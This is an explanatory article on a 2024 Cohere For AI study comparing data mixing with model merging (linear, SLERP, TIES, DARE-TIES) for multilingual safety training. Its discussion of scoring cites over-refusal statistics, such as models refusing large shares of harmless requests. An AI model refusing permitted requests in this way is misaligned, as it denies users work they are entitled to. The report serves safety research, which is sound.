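# Mixing data or merging models for multilingual safety: the 2024 Cohere For AI study

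## What did the study ask, and how did it measure safety and general ability?

A large language model generates text from a prompt using billions of numbers, called weights, that developers adjust during training. The longest stage of training uses general text. In shorter later stages, known as fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights further on a smaller set of examples with a particular purpose. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers, such as instructions for building a bomb. Developers also fine-tune for general usefulness, and they want one model that is both safe and useful in every language its users speak.

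Two obvious ways to train a model for both safety and general ability are data mixing and model merging. In data mixing, the developer trains a single model on a blend of safety and general examples. In model merging, the developer trains separate models and then combines their weights without further training. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in six languages. The authors, Aakanksha (who publishes under a single name), Arash Ahmadian, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, Beyza Ermis, Marzieh Fadaee and Sara Hooker, worked at the AI company Cohere and its research lab Cohere For AI, since renamed Cohere Labs. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 14 October 2024 with the subtitle "Optimizing for Diverse Multi-Task Learning". They also took a version to SafeGenAi, a workshop at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, with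 the subtitle "Optimizing for Performance and Safety in Multilingual Contexts". The workshop subtitle describes the experiments better, since safety and general ability are the only two tasks in them.

### Why other languages make the problem harder

Most safety research concerns English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from computational linguistics venues and found that researchers studied English almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. It also examined 24 top-ranked models with published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and testing in more than one language.

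Multilingual safety data are correspondingly scarce. Of the 144 open safety datasets that *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed, 113 were in English only, and just six consisted of good example conversations made for training. In October 2026, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) still described open multilingual safety data as scarce. It explained that native speakers are expensive to recruit for the unpleasant work of producing such data, machine translation loses local context, and language models often refuse to write or translate harmful prompts.

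Safety training in English carries over only partly to other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues gave the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct 200 harmful requests in English, and it complied with none of them, but it complied with 13.7% of the translated requests. The Polish research institute NASK similarly found, from controlled training runs in 12 European languages, that training in English alone was not enough, even when the categories of harm stayed the same.

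Safety training can also reduce a model's general ability. Training Aya 101, an earlier Cohere For AI model, to refuse harmful requests cut harmful answers by 78–89%, as judged by human experts, but the general quality of its answers fell (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, *Translating Safety*, 2024).

A developer who mixes data must choose the proportion of safety examples before training, and trying another proportion requires another training run. Merging lets the developer make part of that decision after training. Aakanksha and colleagues asked which approach better balances safety and general ability, and they tested two kinds of merging. In objective-based merging, they combined a model trained only on safety data with one trained only on general data. In language-based merging, they combined models each trained on a mix of safety and general data in a single language. They tried four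 merging algorithms, the simplest of which was a weighted average.

### Two ways to fine-tune

Every model in the study started from the same earlier checkpoint (a saved set of weights) of Aya 23 8B, Cohere For AI's multilingual model with about eight billion weights. This base model could already follow instructions, but its developers had not optimised it for safety.

The team applied two training methods, and the fullest account of both is in their previous paper, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, which also supplied the data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y_+$, and adjusts the weights so as to make that answer more probable. If $\pi_\theta(y_+|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer, the quantity to minimise is

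$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_+|x)$$

which is zero when the model is certain to give the good answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs a pair of answers to each prompt, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. It compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy, taken before DPO began. Let $r_+$ be the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer, divided by the probability that the reference copy gives to it, and let $r_-$ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss is then

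$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log r_+ - \beta \log r_-\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$, which the team set at 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to a departure from the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

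When the team ran DPO directly on the base model, the resulting model gave harmful answers to 22.36% of test prompts. Running SFT before DPO lowered this to 14.19% and also greatly improved the general score. Below, "DPO" means this two-step recipe unless the text says otherwise.

### Where the training data came from

The safety data is based on the Aya Red-teaming set, which the team built for the *Prism* paper. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Paid native speakers wrote 7,419 harmful prompts in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino, about 900 per language, across nine categories such as hate speech, self-harm and violence. They translated each prompt into English and labelled the harm "global" or "local". For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is global, while a question about why the Badjao, an indigenous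 people of the Philippines, should not get an education is local, because a reader needs to know the history to see the whole harm. About a third of the prompts are labelled local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The boundary between the labels is probably unclear, since many earlier submissions got the label wrong, according to the instructions to annotators.

The seven thousand prompts had no answers, so they could not be used for training as they were. Aakanksha and colleagues took 100 prompts per language as seeds, half global and half local, and had Cohere's model Command R+ rephrase them into many variants. Command R+ and a larger version of Aya 23 each answered every variant, and OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the better of the two answers. The team used the resulting pairs for DPO and the preferred answers alone for SFT. The ranking made SFT more effective, as a model trained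 on GPT-4's choices gave harmful answers to 13.59% of test prompts, compared with 20.99% for one trained on answers picked at random from the pairs.

However, the better of two answers may still be unsafe. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for NASK's dataset, whose builders kept a pair of answers only if two separate safety classifiers both judged the refusal safe and at least one of them flagged the compliant answer as unsafe.

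For general ability, the team sampled 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback Binarized, an English collection of ranked answers, and translated them into the other languages with the machine translation model NLLB-3.3B. To avoid teaching the model to write like a translation engine, they kept only the translation of each preferred answer, had Command R+ write a second answer in the target language, and had GPT-4 choose between the two. GPT-4 preferred the Command R+ answer 80% of the time in Spanish but only 43% in Hindi.

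From these two sources came three training sets:

| Training set | Name in the papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only | 100% safety | 5,457 |
| 15% mix | 15% safety | 35,457 |
| General-only | 0% safety | 60,000 |

The safety-only set was meant to show the most harm reduction one could expect, and the general-only set the least. The 15% mix represented a realistic product and was the baseline for evaluating merging. By subtraction, it must contain about 30,000 general examples, half as many as the general-only model was trained on.

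All of these sizes come from the *Prism* paper. The merging paper gives only the percentages and a 1:5 ratio of safety to general data, which is slightly off (5,457 to 30,000 is nearer 1:5.5). The sizes probably apply to the merging paper too. The 15% mix has the same scores in both papers after SFT and after DPO, and the DPO scores also match in each language, so the baseline is almost certainly the same pair of models.

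### How the two scores work

The study measured safety with the English prompts of the Aya Red-teaming set, which the team translated into Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian with NLLB-3.3B so that the questions were the same in every language. GPT-4 then read each prompt with the model's answer and labelled the answer harmful or not. Neither paper gives the number of prompts, but the base model's harm rates in all six languages correspond to whole numbers of harmful answers out of 887 (in English, 330 of 887 is 37.20%), which is the number of English prompts left after removing the 100 seeds from the original 987.

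The merging paper reports the result as harm reduction, the percentage by which a model's share of harmful answers falls below the base model's share. To recover actual rates one needs the base model's figure, which appears only in the *Prism* paper. Averaged over the six languages, the base model gave harmful answers to 31.32% of prompts, and the 15% mix after DPO gave them to 14.19%:

$$\frac{31.32 - 14.19}{31.32} = 0.547$$

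or a harm reduction of 54.7%. A model with that score still answers harmfully about one time in seven on these prompts. The conversion also puts small differences in proportion. One point of harm reduction is worth 0.31 of a percentage point in the actual rate, about three answers in a thousand, so a lead of ten points over the baseline means roughly three fewer harmful answers per hundred prompts.

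Averages hide some differences between languages. After DPO, the model trained on the 15% mix gave harmful answers to 11.64% of the prompts in English and 18.37% in French. Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the worst language's result beside the average for this reason. In one set of results they reanalysed, the model Vicuna averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness but scored 18 in Bengali. The merging paper reports averages in its main results and each language separately in an appendix.

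The study measures general ability as a win rate on Dolly-200, a set of 200 everyday open-ended prompts translated into each language. For each prompt, GPT-4 compares an answer from the base model with one from the model under test, and picks one or declares a tie. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which it picks the tested model. After DPO, the 15% mix won 71.0% of comparisons, lost 26.1% and tied the rest. Because ties count as non-wins, a model can have a win rate below 50% and still win more often than it loses. For example, the model that went through DPO without SFT won 48% of comparisons and lost 39%. Every comparison is with the base model, so two models with win rates of 71% and 78% have not been compared directly with each other.

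### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4 is a lenient judge of harm. For the *Prism* paper, Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of the six languages to label answers to a sample of the red-teaming prompts, and compared their labels with GPT-4's:

| Model | Harmful, by GPT-4 | Harmful, by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| SFT | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |
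| DPO without SFT | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| DPO after SFT | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

The team took this as a high level of agreement, which seems generous. People found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 in three of the four models, and when most answers are harmless, two judges will often agree by chance. Two raters who labelled at random, at the rates in the last row, would agree about 64% of the time, so 79.7% is a moderate result. The check does support the ordering, since people and GPT-4 ranked the four models identically. It also supports the relative improvement, though people found a somewhat smaller one. On this sample, DPO after SFT cut harm by 53% according to GPT-4 and by 46% according to people. The check was too coarse to show whether people would see differences of a few points between two well-trained models.

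GPT-4 also chose the preferred answers in the training data, so the models were trained on GPT-4's preferences before GPT-4 graded them. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) raised this concern about circular judging in a review of 43 multilingual safety studies, more than half of which used language models as judges. In the Cohere study, the circularity should inflate the scores of every trained model relative to the base model. It should affect the comparison between mixing and merging less, because both methods used training data with answers chosen by GPT-4.

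Translating the test prompts made the languages comparable, but it had drawbacks. Peppin and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the merging paper, warned that translated safety prompts can lose their harmful intent or turn into nonsense, and a harmless reply to nonsense still counts as safe. English prompts also leave out harms particular to, say, Hindi speakers. The *Prism* paper also tested prompts that annotators wrote in their own languages, and the results differed considerably. After DPO, harm fell by 72.4% in Hindi and 79.0% in Arabic on these prompts, compared with 42.7% and 57.9% on the translated ones. In French, it fell by less on the annotators' prompts (32.1%) than on the translated ones (42.2%). The merging paper uses only the translated test.

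The study also reports no test of needless refusal. A model can get a perfect score on harm by refusing anything that looks risky. Neuwinger and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B complied with at most 0.5% of harmful requests on their two main tests, but refused 32% and 45% of harmless requests with similar wording. Their human raters agreed that the requests were harmless in only 65% of cases, so the true figures are likely lower. The problem also varies by language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Dolly-200 would expose a model that refuses everything, since GPT-4 would presumably prefer the base model's answers, but it has few prompts that would expose a model that refuses only harmless questions that sound risky, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

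A win rate on open-ended prompts does not fully measure ability. In the *Prism* paper, the team also tested translation with FLORES-200, a benchmark that scores a model's translations by their overlap with reference translations. On translation from English into the other languages, the base model scored 32.29, and the model trained on the 15% mix scored 29.47 after SFT and 25.69 after DPO. The DPO model's score was about a fifth lower than the base model's, even though it won 71% of their comparisons on open-ended prompts. The team attributed the decline to a lack of translation examples in the training data. The merging paper reports no translation scores, so it is unknown whether merging reduces this loss or increases it.

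Finally, some answers fit neither label. A multilingual model may reply to a harmful prompt in the wrong language, translate it instead of answering, or produce gibberish, and a judge with only two options will usually label all of these "not harmful". *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a 2026 Cohere Labs post by community researchers, suggests how large this error could be. They tested Tiny Aya Global, a later Aya model, on harmful prompts that switched between languages mid-sentence. With two labels, the model would have been rated 96% safe, but it refused only 66% of the prompts, and most of the rest were confused answers. Prompts in a single language probably cause less confusion, though neither Cohere For AI paper measured it.

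## How does each merging method combine the weights?

Two models with the same architecture have matching sets of weights, so a developer can merge them by combining each weight in one model with its counterpart in the other. The merged model won't necessarily work, because the weights in a network depend on one another. Averaging two networks that were trained from different random starting weights usually produces a model that performs poorly.

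### Why averaging can work at all

A model's eight billion weights can be pictured as the coordinates of a point in a space with eight billion dimensions. Every point has a loss, which is low when the model at that point does its task well. The average of two models is the point halfway between them, and it works if the loss stays low along the straight line from one to the other. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity.

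Averaging weights usually works for models fine-tuned from the same base. Song and Zheng (2026) give two reasons in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. First, fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so the models tend to stay in the same low-loss region. Second, the models inherit the same ordering of internal units from the base. A network's units can be rearranged without changing what it computes, so two networks trained from scratch may keep the same feature in different places, and averaging them would blend unrelated features.

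Song and Zheng also give a limit on the damage. If $L$ is the greatest curvature of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, then

$$\mathcal{L}\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} + \frac{L}{8}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

The last term shrinks with the square of the distance between the models. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on safety data, which is low for the safety-only model and higher for the general-only model. Even when the two models are very close, the bound guarantees only that the merged model is about as safe as their average by this measure. A developer would want it to keep most of the safety-only model's safety, and only experiments can show whether it does.

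### Task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the weights of the model it started from:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that supervised fine-tuning typically changes a weight by no more than 0.002, while long further pretraining can change it by around 0.03.

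This example uses a model with only three weights, and much larger changes than in a real model, to keep the arithmetic simple. The safety-only model has the task vector (0.4, −0.3, 0.05) and the general-only model has (0.2, 0.5, −0.02). Both fine-tunings raised the first weight and hardly changed the third, but they moved the second in opposite directions.

Task vectors also show how merging relates to data mixing. Crisostomi (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* that a task vector approximates a gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights and lower the loss. If each fine-tuning were a single gradient step over its whole dataset, merging would be a form of mixing, because adding the two task vectors would give the same weights as one step on the sum of the two losses. But fine-tuning takes many steps. After the first, the separately trained models compute their steps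 from different weights, while a model trained on mixed data keeps adjusting to both kinds of example at once.

### Linear averaging

The simplest method multiplies each model's weights by a coefficient $\alpha_i$ and adds the results, with coefficients that sum to one:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \alpha_i \tau_i$$

Averaging the models is the same as averaging their task vectors and adding the result to the base model, because the coefficients sum to one.

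With equal coefficients, the merged changes in the example are (0.3, 0.1, 0.015). The second weight's changes of −0.3 and 0.5 mostly cancel, averaging to 0.1. Raising the safety coefficient to 0.7 gives (0.34, −0.06, 0.029), so the second weight moves in the same direction as in safety training, but only a fifth as far. Averaging also dilutes changes that don't conflict. If only one model changed a weight, an equal average halves that change.

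### SLERP

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. If $\Omega$ is the angle between the two weight vectors and $t$ runs from 0 (only the first model) to 1 (only the second), then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2, \qquad w_1 = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

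SLERP is meant to preserve length. For example, the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1. Their linear average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71 because the straight line between them passes inside the unit circle. SLERP at $t = 0.5$ multiplies each vector by sin 45° / sin 90°, or 0.71, and adds the results to get (0.71, 0.71), which still has length 1. For vectors of equal length separated by an angle $\Omega$, the two midpoints point in the same direction, but SLERP's is longer by a factor of $1/\cos(\Omega/2)$.

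Standard SLERP takes exactly two models, so a developer who wants to merge three must merge two of them and then merge the result with the third. The order can change the outcome, as Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) point out in *SimMerge*, a follow-up that shares several authors with the 2024 study.

### TIES

TIES addresses the cancellation that spoiled the second weight in the example. The name is short for "trim, elect sign and merge". Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, who introduced the method, apply it to task vectors in these steps:

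1. In each task vector, keep the largest changes, by default the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes across the models. The sign of the total becomes the elected sign.
3. For each weight, average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.
4. Multiply the result by a scaling factor $\lambda$ and add it to the base model.

In symbols, if $\hat\tau_i^p$ is model $i$'s trimmed change to weight $p$, and $A^p$ is the set of models whose change has the elected sign, then

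$$\gamma^p = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i \hat\tau_i^p\right), \qquad \tau_{\text{merged}}^p = \frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{i \in A^p} \hat\tau_i^p$$

In the example, suppose trimming removes the third entry from both vectors, leaving (0.4, −0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.5, 0). The totals for the first two weights are 0.6 and 0.2, so both elected signs are positive. The first weight gets the average of 0.4 and 0.2. The second gets 0.5 alone, since −0.3 doesn't match the elected sign. With $\lambda = 1$ the merged task vector is (0.3, 0.5, 0), and the safety change to the second weight is lost.

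Whenever two models' changes to a weight have opposite signs, the merge keeps the larger change in full and discards the smaller one. This could favour either objective, depending on which model has the larger changes where they disagree.

When Yadav and colleagues trimmed eleven task-specific models, keeping only the top 20% of changes in each, average performance stayed about the same. Their merged models still scored well below models trained on mixed data. On the language model T5-large, one model trained on all the tasks' data together scored 88.1, while the best TIES merge of separately trained models scored 76.9.

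The 2024 study describes TIES with two short formulas that do not match this procedure:

$$s = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{sign}(\theta_i)\right), \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = s\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\theta_i|$$

The formulas use the full weights $\theta_i$ where the original method uses task vectors. Two models fine-tuned from the same base will have the same sign for nearly every weight, so a sign election on full weights would find few conflicts. The formulas also count signs without regard to size, so two models that disagree always tie. Even with the trimmed task vectors in the example, they would leave the second weight unchanged, while the original method changes it by 0.5. They also average the sizes of all $N$ values, including those with the losing sign, although the accompanying text describes averaging only the values that agree.

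The formulas are probably loose notation and not what Aakanksha and colleagues ran. They used Arcee's *mergekit*, an open-source merging library whose documentation describes TIES as thinning out task vectors and then applying a sign consensus.

### DARE-TIES

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins out task vectors at random. It sets each change to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the survivors by $1/(1-p)$:

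$$\hat\tau^p_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ \tau^p_i/(1-p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The superscript labels the weight, while the $p$ in the fraction is the drop probability. On average, a change keeps its original value, because $(1-p)\cdot\tau/(1-p) = \tau$. Each unit in a network adds up many weighted inputs, so random errors in individual weights largely cancel. Yu and colleagues, who introduced DARE, found that they could drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance. Without rescaling, dropping just 30–40% made results noticeably worse. The method failed on models with large changes, such as those after long further pretraining.

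DARE-TIES combines this random dropping with TIES's sign election and averaging. In mergekit, random dropping replaces trimming by size, so the result depends on the draw. Suppose $p = 0.5$ and the draw removes the second entry of the safety vector and the first of the general vector. Doubling the remaining entries gives (0.8, 0, 0.1) and (0, 1.0, −0.04), which the original TIES election and averaging merge into (0.8, 1.0, 0.1).

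The guarantee about averages covers only the dropping and rescaling. Averaging only the surviving changes, without counting the zeros, can still inflate the result. In the example, the first weight's merged change averages 0.45 over all possible draws, compared with 0.3 under both linear averaging and ordinary TIES. An implementation can offset this inflation with its scaling factor.

### Gradient weighting and the search for settings

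Each method needs a blend ratio that sets how much each model contributes. Aakanksha and colleagues searched over the values 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. They kept the ratio constant across the network for linear merging, but for SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES they used "gradient weighting", which varies the ratio across the network. The term is unrelated to the gradients used in training.

Mergekit users can give a list of numbers instead of a single ratio, and the software spaces them evenly across the network's layers and interpolates between them. The paper's example is the list [0, 0.5, 1], where each number is the first model's share. In a network with 33 layers, layer 1 would come entirely from the second model, layer 9 would be weighted one quarter toward the first model, layer 17 would be an equal blend, and layer 33 would come entirely from the first model. The practice is common in SLERP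 merges. The developers of a family of Portuguese models, described in *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025), also gave mergekit a list of values for $t$.

Gradient weighting lets a developer, for example, keep the safety model's late layers almost intact while taking the early layers from the general model, which no constant ratio can do. It also creates more possible merges to search. With one constant ratio for two models, the five values allow five merges, two of which return one of the parents. A list of three ratios allows 5³, or 125. The paper does not report the lengths of its lists, the values in them, or what share of the changes TIES and DARE-TIES kept.

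### When SLERP and linear averaging nearly coincide

The smaller the angle $\Omega$ between the two weight vectors, the closer SLERP is to linear averaging. When $\Omega$ is small, $\sin\Omega$ is almost equal to $\Omega$, so the coefficients in the SLERP formula are almost exactly $1-t$ and $t$, as in a linear average.

SLERP and linear averaging can give nearly the same result, as the worked example shows. If all three base weights are 10, the safety-only model is (10.4, 9.7, 10.05) and the general-only model is (10.2, 10.5, 9.98). The angle between them is only about 2.5°, even though their task vectors are 105° apart, because both models are mostly made of the same base. SLERP's midpoint changes the base by (0.302, 0.102, 0.017), compared with (0.3, 0.1, 0.015) for linear averaging. The Cohere For AI study's formula applies SLERP to the full weights. Applying it to the task vectors instead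 would give a midpoint of (0.49, 0.16, 0.02), about 65% larger than the linear average. Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues used this variant in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024), and Arcee now offers it as a separate method called NuSLERP.

FusionBench, another merging library, switches from SLERP to linear interpolation when the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors exceeds 0.9995, or when the angle is below about 1.8°. There is no such rule in the mergekit README, but it would make little difference, because the two methods give nearly the same result at small angles.

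In the study, SLERP beat linear merging on harm reduction by about nine points. If the safety-only and general-only models were nearly parallel, SLERP's arc can explain little of that gap, and gradient weighting is the more likely cause. This is an inference, because Aakanksha and colleagues did not report the angles between their models or run SLERP with a constant ratio.

Other merges give it some support. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) merged a medical model with a chat model, both derived from Llama 2 7B. The linear and SLERP merges scored within half a point of each other on all six tests. Bolton and colleagues used a fixed equal blend for 240 merges of two models, and linear averaging came out best in 96, SLERP in 88 and TIES in 56. We would expect linear averaging and SLERP to win about equally often if small random differences decided between them,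 but this could also happen if each method suited different models.

However, fine-tunes of one base are not always nearly parallel. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) compares a vision-language model with a version fine-tuned to control robots, and reports cosines of about 0.80–0.85 in the earliest layers and 0.65–0.70 in the deepest. At a cosine of 0.65, SLERP's midpoint is 10% longer than the linear one. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) also found that linear, SLERP and DARE-TIES merges followed distinct paths as the blend between pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions varied. The Cohere models were trained far more lightly than a robot controller, with at most 60,000 examples for SFT, so they probably stayed closer together. A direct test would be easy, because mergekit also accepts lists of ratios for linear merging,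 so one could repeat the linear merge with the list that SLERP used.

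## Did merging a safety model with a general model beat mixing, and was the comparison fair?

To test objective-based merging, Aakanksha and colleagues merged the safety-only model with the general-only model using each of the four methods, once after SFT and once after DPO. The table shows harm reductions and win rates averaged over the six languages, with the difference from the 15% mix in parentheses.

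| Model | Harm reduction, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Harm reduction, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-only | 41.4 (−15.2) | 70.0 (+2.6) | 39.2 (−15.5) | 70.7 (−0.3) |
| 15% mix | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety-only | 64.4 (+7.8) | 64.8 (−2.6) | 68.2 (+13.5) | 75.0 (+4.0) |
| Linear merge | 49.1 (−7.5) | 76.0 (+8.6) | 48.6 (−6.1) | 75.0 (+4.0) |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 (+1.6) | 72.6 (+5.2) | 57.8 (+3.1) | 78.0 (+7.0) |
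| TIES merge | 45.2 (−11.4) | 74.9 (+7.5) | 65.1 (+10.4) | 63.6 (−7.4) |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 (−0.5) | 70.0 (+2.6) | 55.9 (+1.2) | 78.5 (+7.5) |

Aakanksha and colleagues concluded that merging beats mixing and that SLERP best balances safety and general performance. After DPO, the SLERP merge cut harm by 57.8% and won 78.0% of its comparisons with the base model, while the 15% mix cut harm by 54.7% and won 71.0%. SLERP also beat the mix on both measures after SFT. The team ranked the methods by averaging their gains over the mix on the two measures. After DPO, that average was about 5.1 points for SLERP and 4.4 for DARE-TIES.

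Merging helped general ability more reliably than safety. Seven of the eight merges had a higher win rate than the mix, but only four were safer. Three improved both scores: SLERP after SFT, SLERP after DPO, and DARE-TIES after DPO.

Aakanksha and colleagues report gains of "up to" 8% in general performance and 10% in safety, both in the abstract and again in the workshop version. The two gains come from different models. TIES merging after DPO gained 10.4 points of harm reduction but lost 7.4 points of win rate. Linear merging after SFT gained 8.6 points of win rate but lost 7.5 points of harm reduction. The body of the paper makes this clear, but someone who read only the abstract could easily think one model achieved both gains.

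### SFT merges and DPO merges

The authors also concluded that merging works better after DPO than after SFT. On average, the four DPO merges beat the mix by 2.8 points of win rate and 2.2 points of harm reduction. The SFT merges gained about 6 points of win rate, but by the authors' figures they were 4.6 points less safe than the mix. (That average uses a gain of 1.2 for SLERP, which should be 1.6 according to the scores themselves, so the true figure is nearer 4.5.)

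TIES was the least safe merge after SFT but the safest after DPO, which these averages don't show. When two models' changes to a weight conflict, TIES keeps the larger change, so the general-only model may have made the larger changes during SFT and the safety-only model during DPO. The authors don't report the sizes of the changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the TIES merge after DPO had a lower win rate than either model that went into it, so merging must have damaged something that both could do.

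### How much safer was the SLERP merge?

SLERP's lead of 3.1 points in harm reduction is small in absolute terms. The merged model gave harmful answers to about 13.2% of the red-teaming prompts, compared with 14.2% for the mix.

SLERP's lead also depends slightly on the averaging method. The harm reductions for the mix and the other two training sets match averaging the harm rates over the six languages and then computing the reduction. Those for the merges match computing the reduction in each language and then averaging. SLERP leads by 2.8 points when the first method is used for both models, and by 3.7 when the second is.

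### Results by language

The average also combines large gains in some languages with losses in others. These are the DPO results from the paper's appendix:

| Language | Harm reduction, 15% mix | Harm reduction, SLERP | Win rate, 15% mix | Win rate, SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.8 | 56.1 | 74.0 | 81.0 |
| Hindi | 42.7 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| Arabic | 57.9 | 61.8 | 71.5 | 79.5 |
| French | 42.2 | 55.4 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
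| Spanish | 54.9 | 49.6 | 78.0 | 84.0 |
| Russian | 58.1 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 77.5 |

SLERP had a higher win rate than the mix in every language. Safety improved most in Hindi, where the share of harmful answers fell from 15.5% to about 10.5%. It also improved a lot in French, but got worse in Spanish and in English, where the share of harmful answers rose from 11.6% to about 16.3%. After SFT, SLERP was safer than the mix only in Hindi and French.

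All eight merges were less safe in English than the mix. They come from only two pairs of models, so they aren't independent evidence, but the losses are large. Three of the four DPO merges were less safe in English than even the general-only model, which reduced harm by 59.1%. The linear merge did worst, reducing harm by 33.4% and giving harmful answers to about a quarter of the English prompts. The authors call the English result surprising and don't explain it.

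A developer who cares most about the language where a model is least safe might still prefer the SLERP merge. Its highest rate of harmful answers was about 16.9%, in Spanish, compared with 18.4% for the mix, in French.

Some figures in the paper's text don't match its appendix. For English under linear merging after DPO, the text gives a 24.87-point fall in safety, but the table implies 35.4 points. For Hindi under SLERP after SFT, the text gives a 12.14-point gain, but the table implies 17.8 points. The tables are probably right, because the merges' harm reductions in the appendix average to the figures in the main table.

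### Merging before DPO, and the weight of the safety model

The team also tried merging earlier in training. They merged the two SFT models with SLERP and then ran DPO on the result, instead of running DPO on each model and merging last:

| Order of steps | Harm reduction | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO, merge | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| SFT, merge, DPO | 61.2 | 74.0 |

The authors say that running DPO after the merge gives better alignment. That order produces a safer model than merging last, with about 12.2% harmful answers, but its win rate is four points lower. By their measure of balance, the two orders are nearly equal, with average gains over the mix of 4.8 points for DPO last and 5.1 for merging last. Running DPO last is more practical because it needs one DPO run instead of two.

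The researchers also varied the weight of the safety-only model in a linear merge. They report that a weight of 0.3 was enough for the merged model to beat the model trained on mixed data on safety, and that the merged model had the higher win rate at every weight they tested.

The claim that a weight of 0.3 on the safety-only model is enough to make a merge safer than the mix is hard to square with the main results. The smallest weight above zero in the team's search was 0.3, so every linear merge of the two models gave the safety-only model at least that much. Both linear merges in the main table should therefore have been safer than the mix, but they fell short by 7.5 and 6.1 points. The test behind the claim may have used different checkpoints from the main table. The authors don't say whether its models had gone through DPO. They did find that more weight on the safety model lowered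 the win rate, which fits the SFT models better, because after DPO the safety-only model had the higher win rate of the two. Without an explanation of the mismatch, I would not rely on the 0.3 figure.

### Was the 15% mix a strong baseline?

The biggest problem for the comparison is that the safety-only model, after DPO, beat the 15% mix on both safety and win rate without any merging. It cut harm by 68.2% and won 75.0% of its comparisons. It was safer than the mix in all six languages and had a higher win rate in five. The model gave harmful answers to about 10.0% of prompts, fewer than any merged model.

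By the study's criterion, the safety-only model gains an average of about 8.8 points over the mix, compared with 5.1 for SLERP, although SLERP's win rate is three points higher. The safety-only model also beat the model that was merged and then trained with DPO, though only by one point on win rate.

In the *Prism* paper, Aakanksha and colleagues ruled out the safety-only model as a realistic competitor because they expected it to lose general ability. Of the three training sets, the safety-only set did produce the lowest win rate after SFT, but it produced the highest after DPO.

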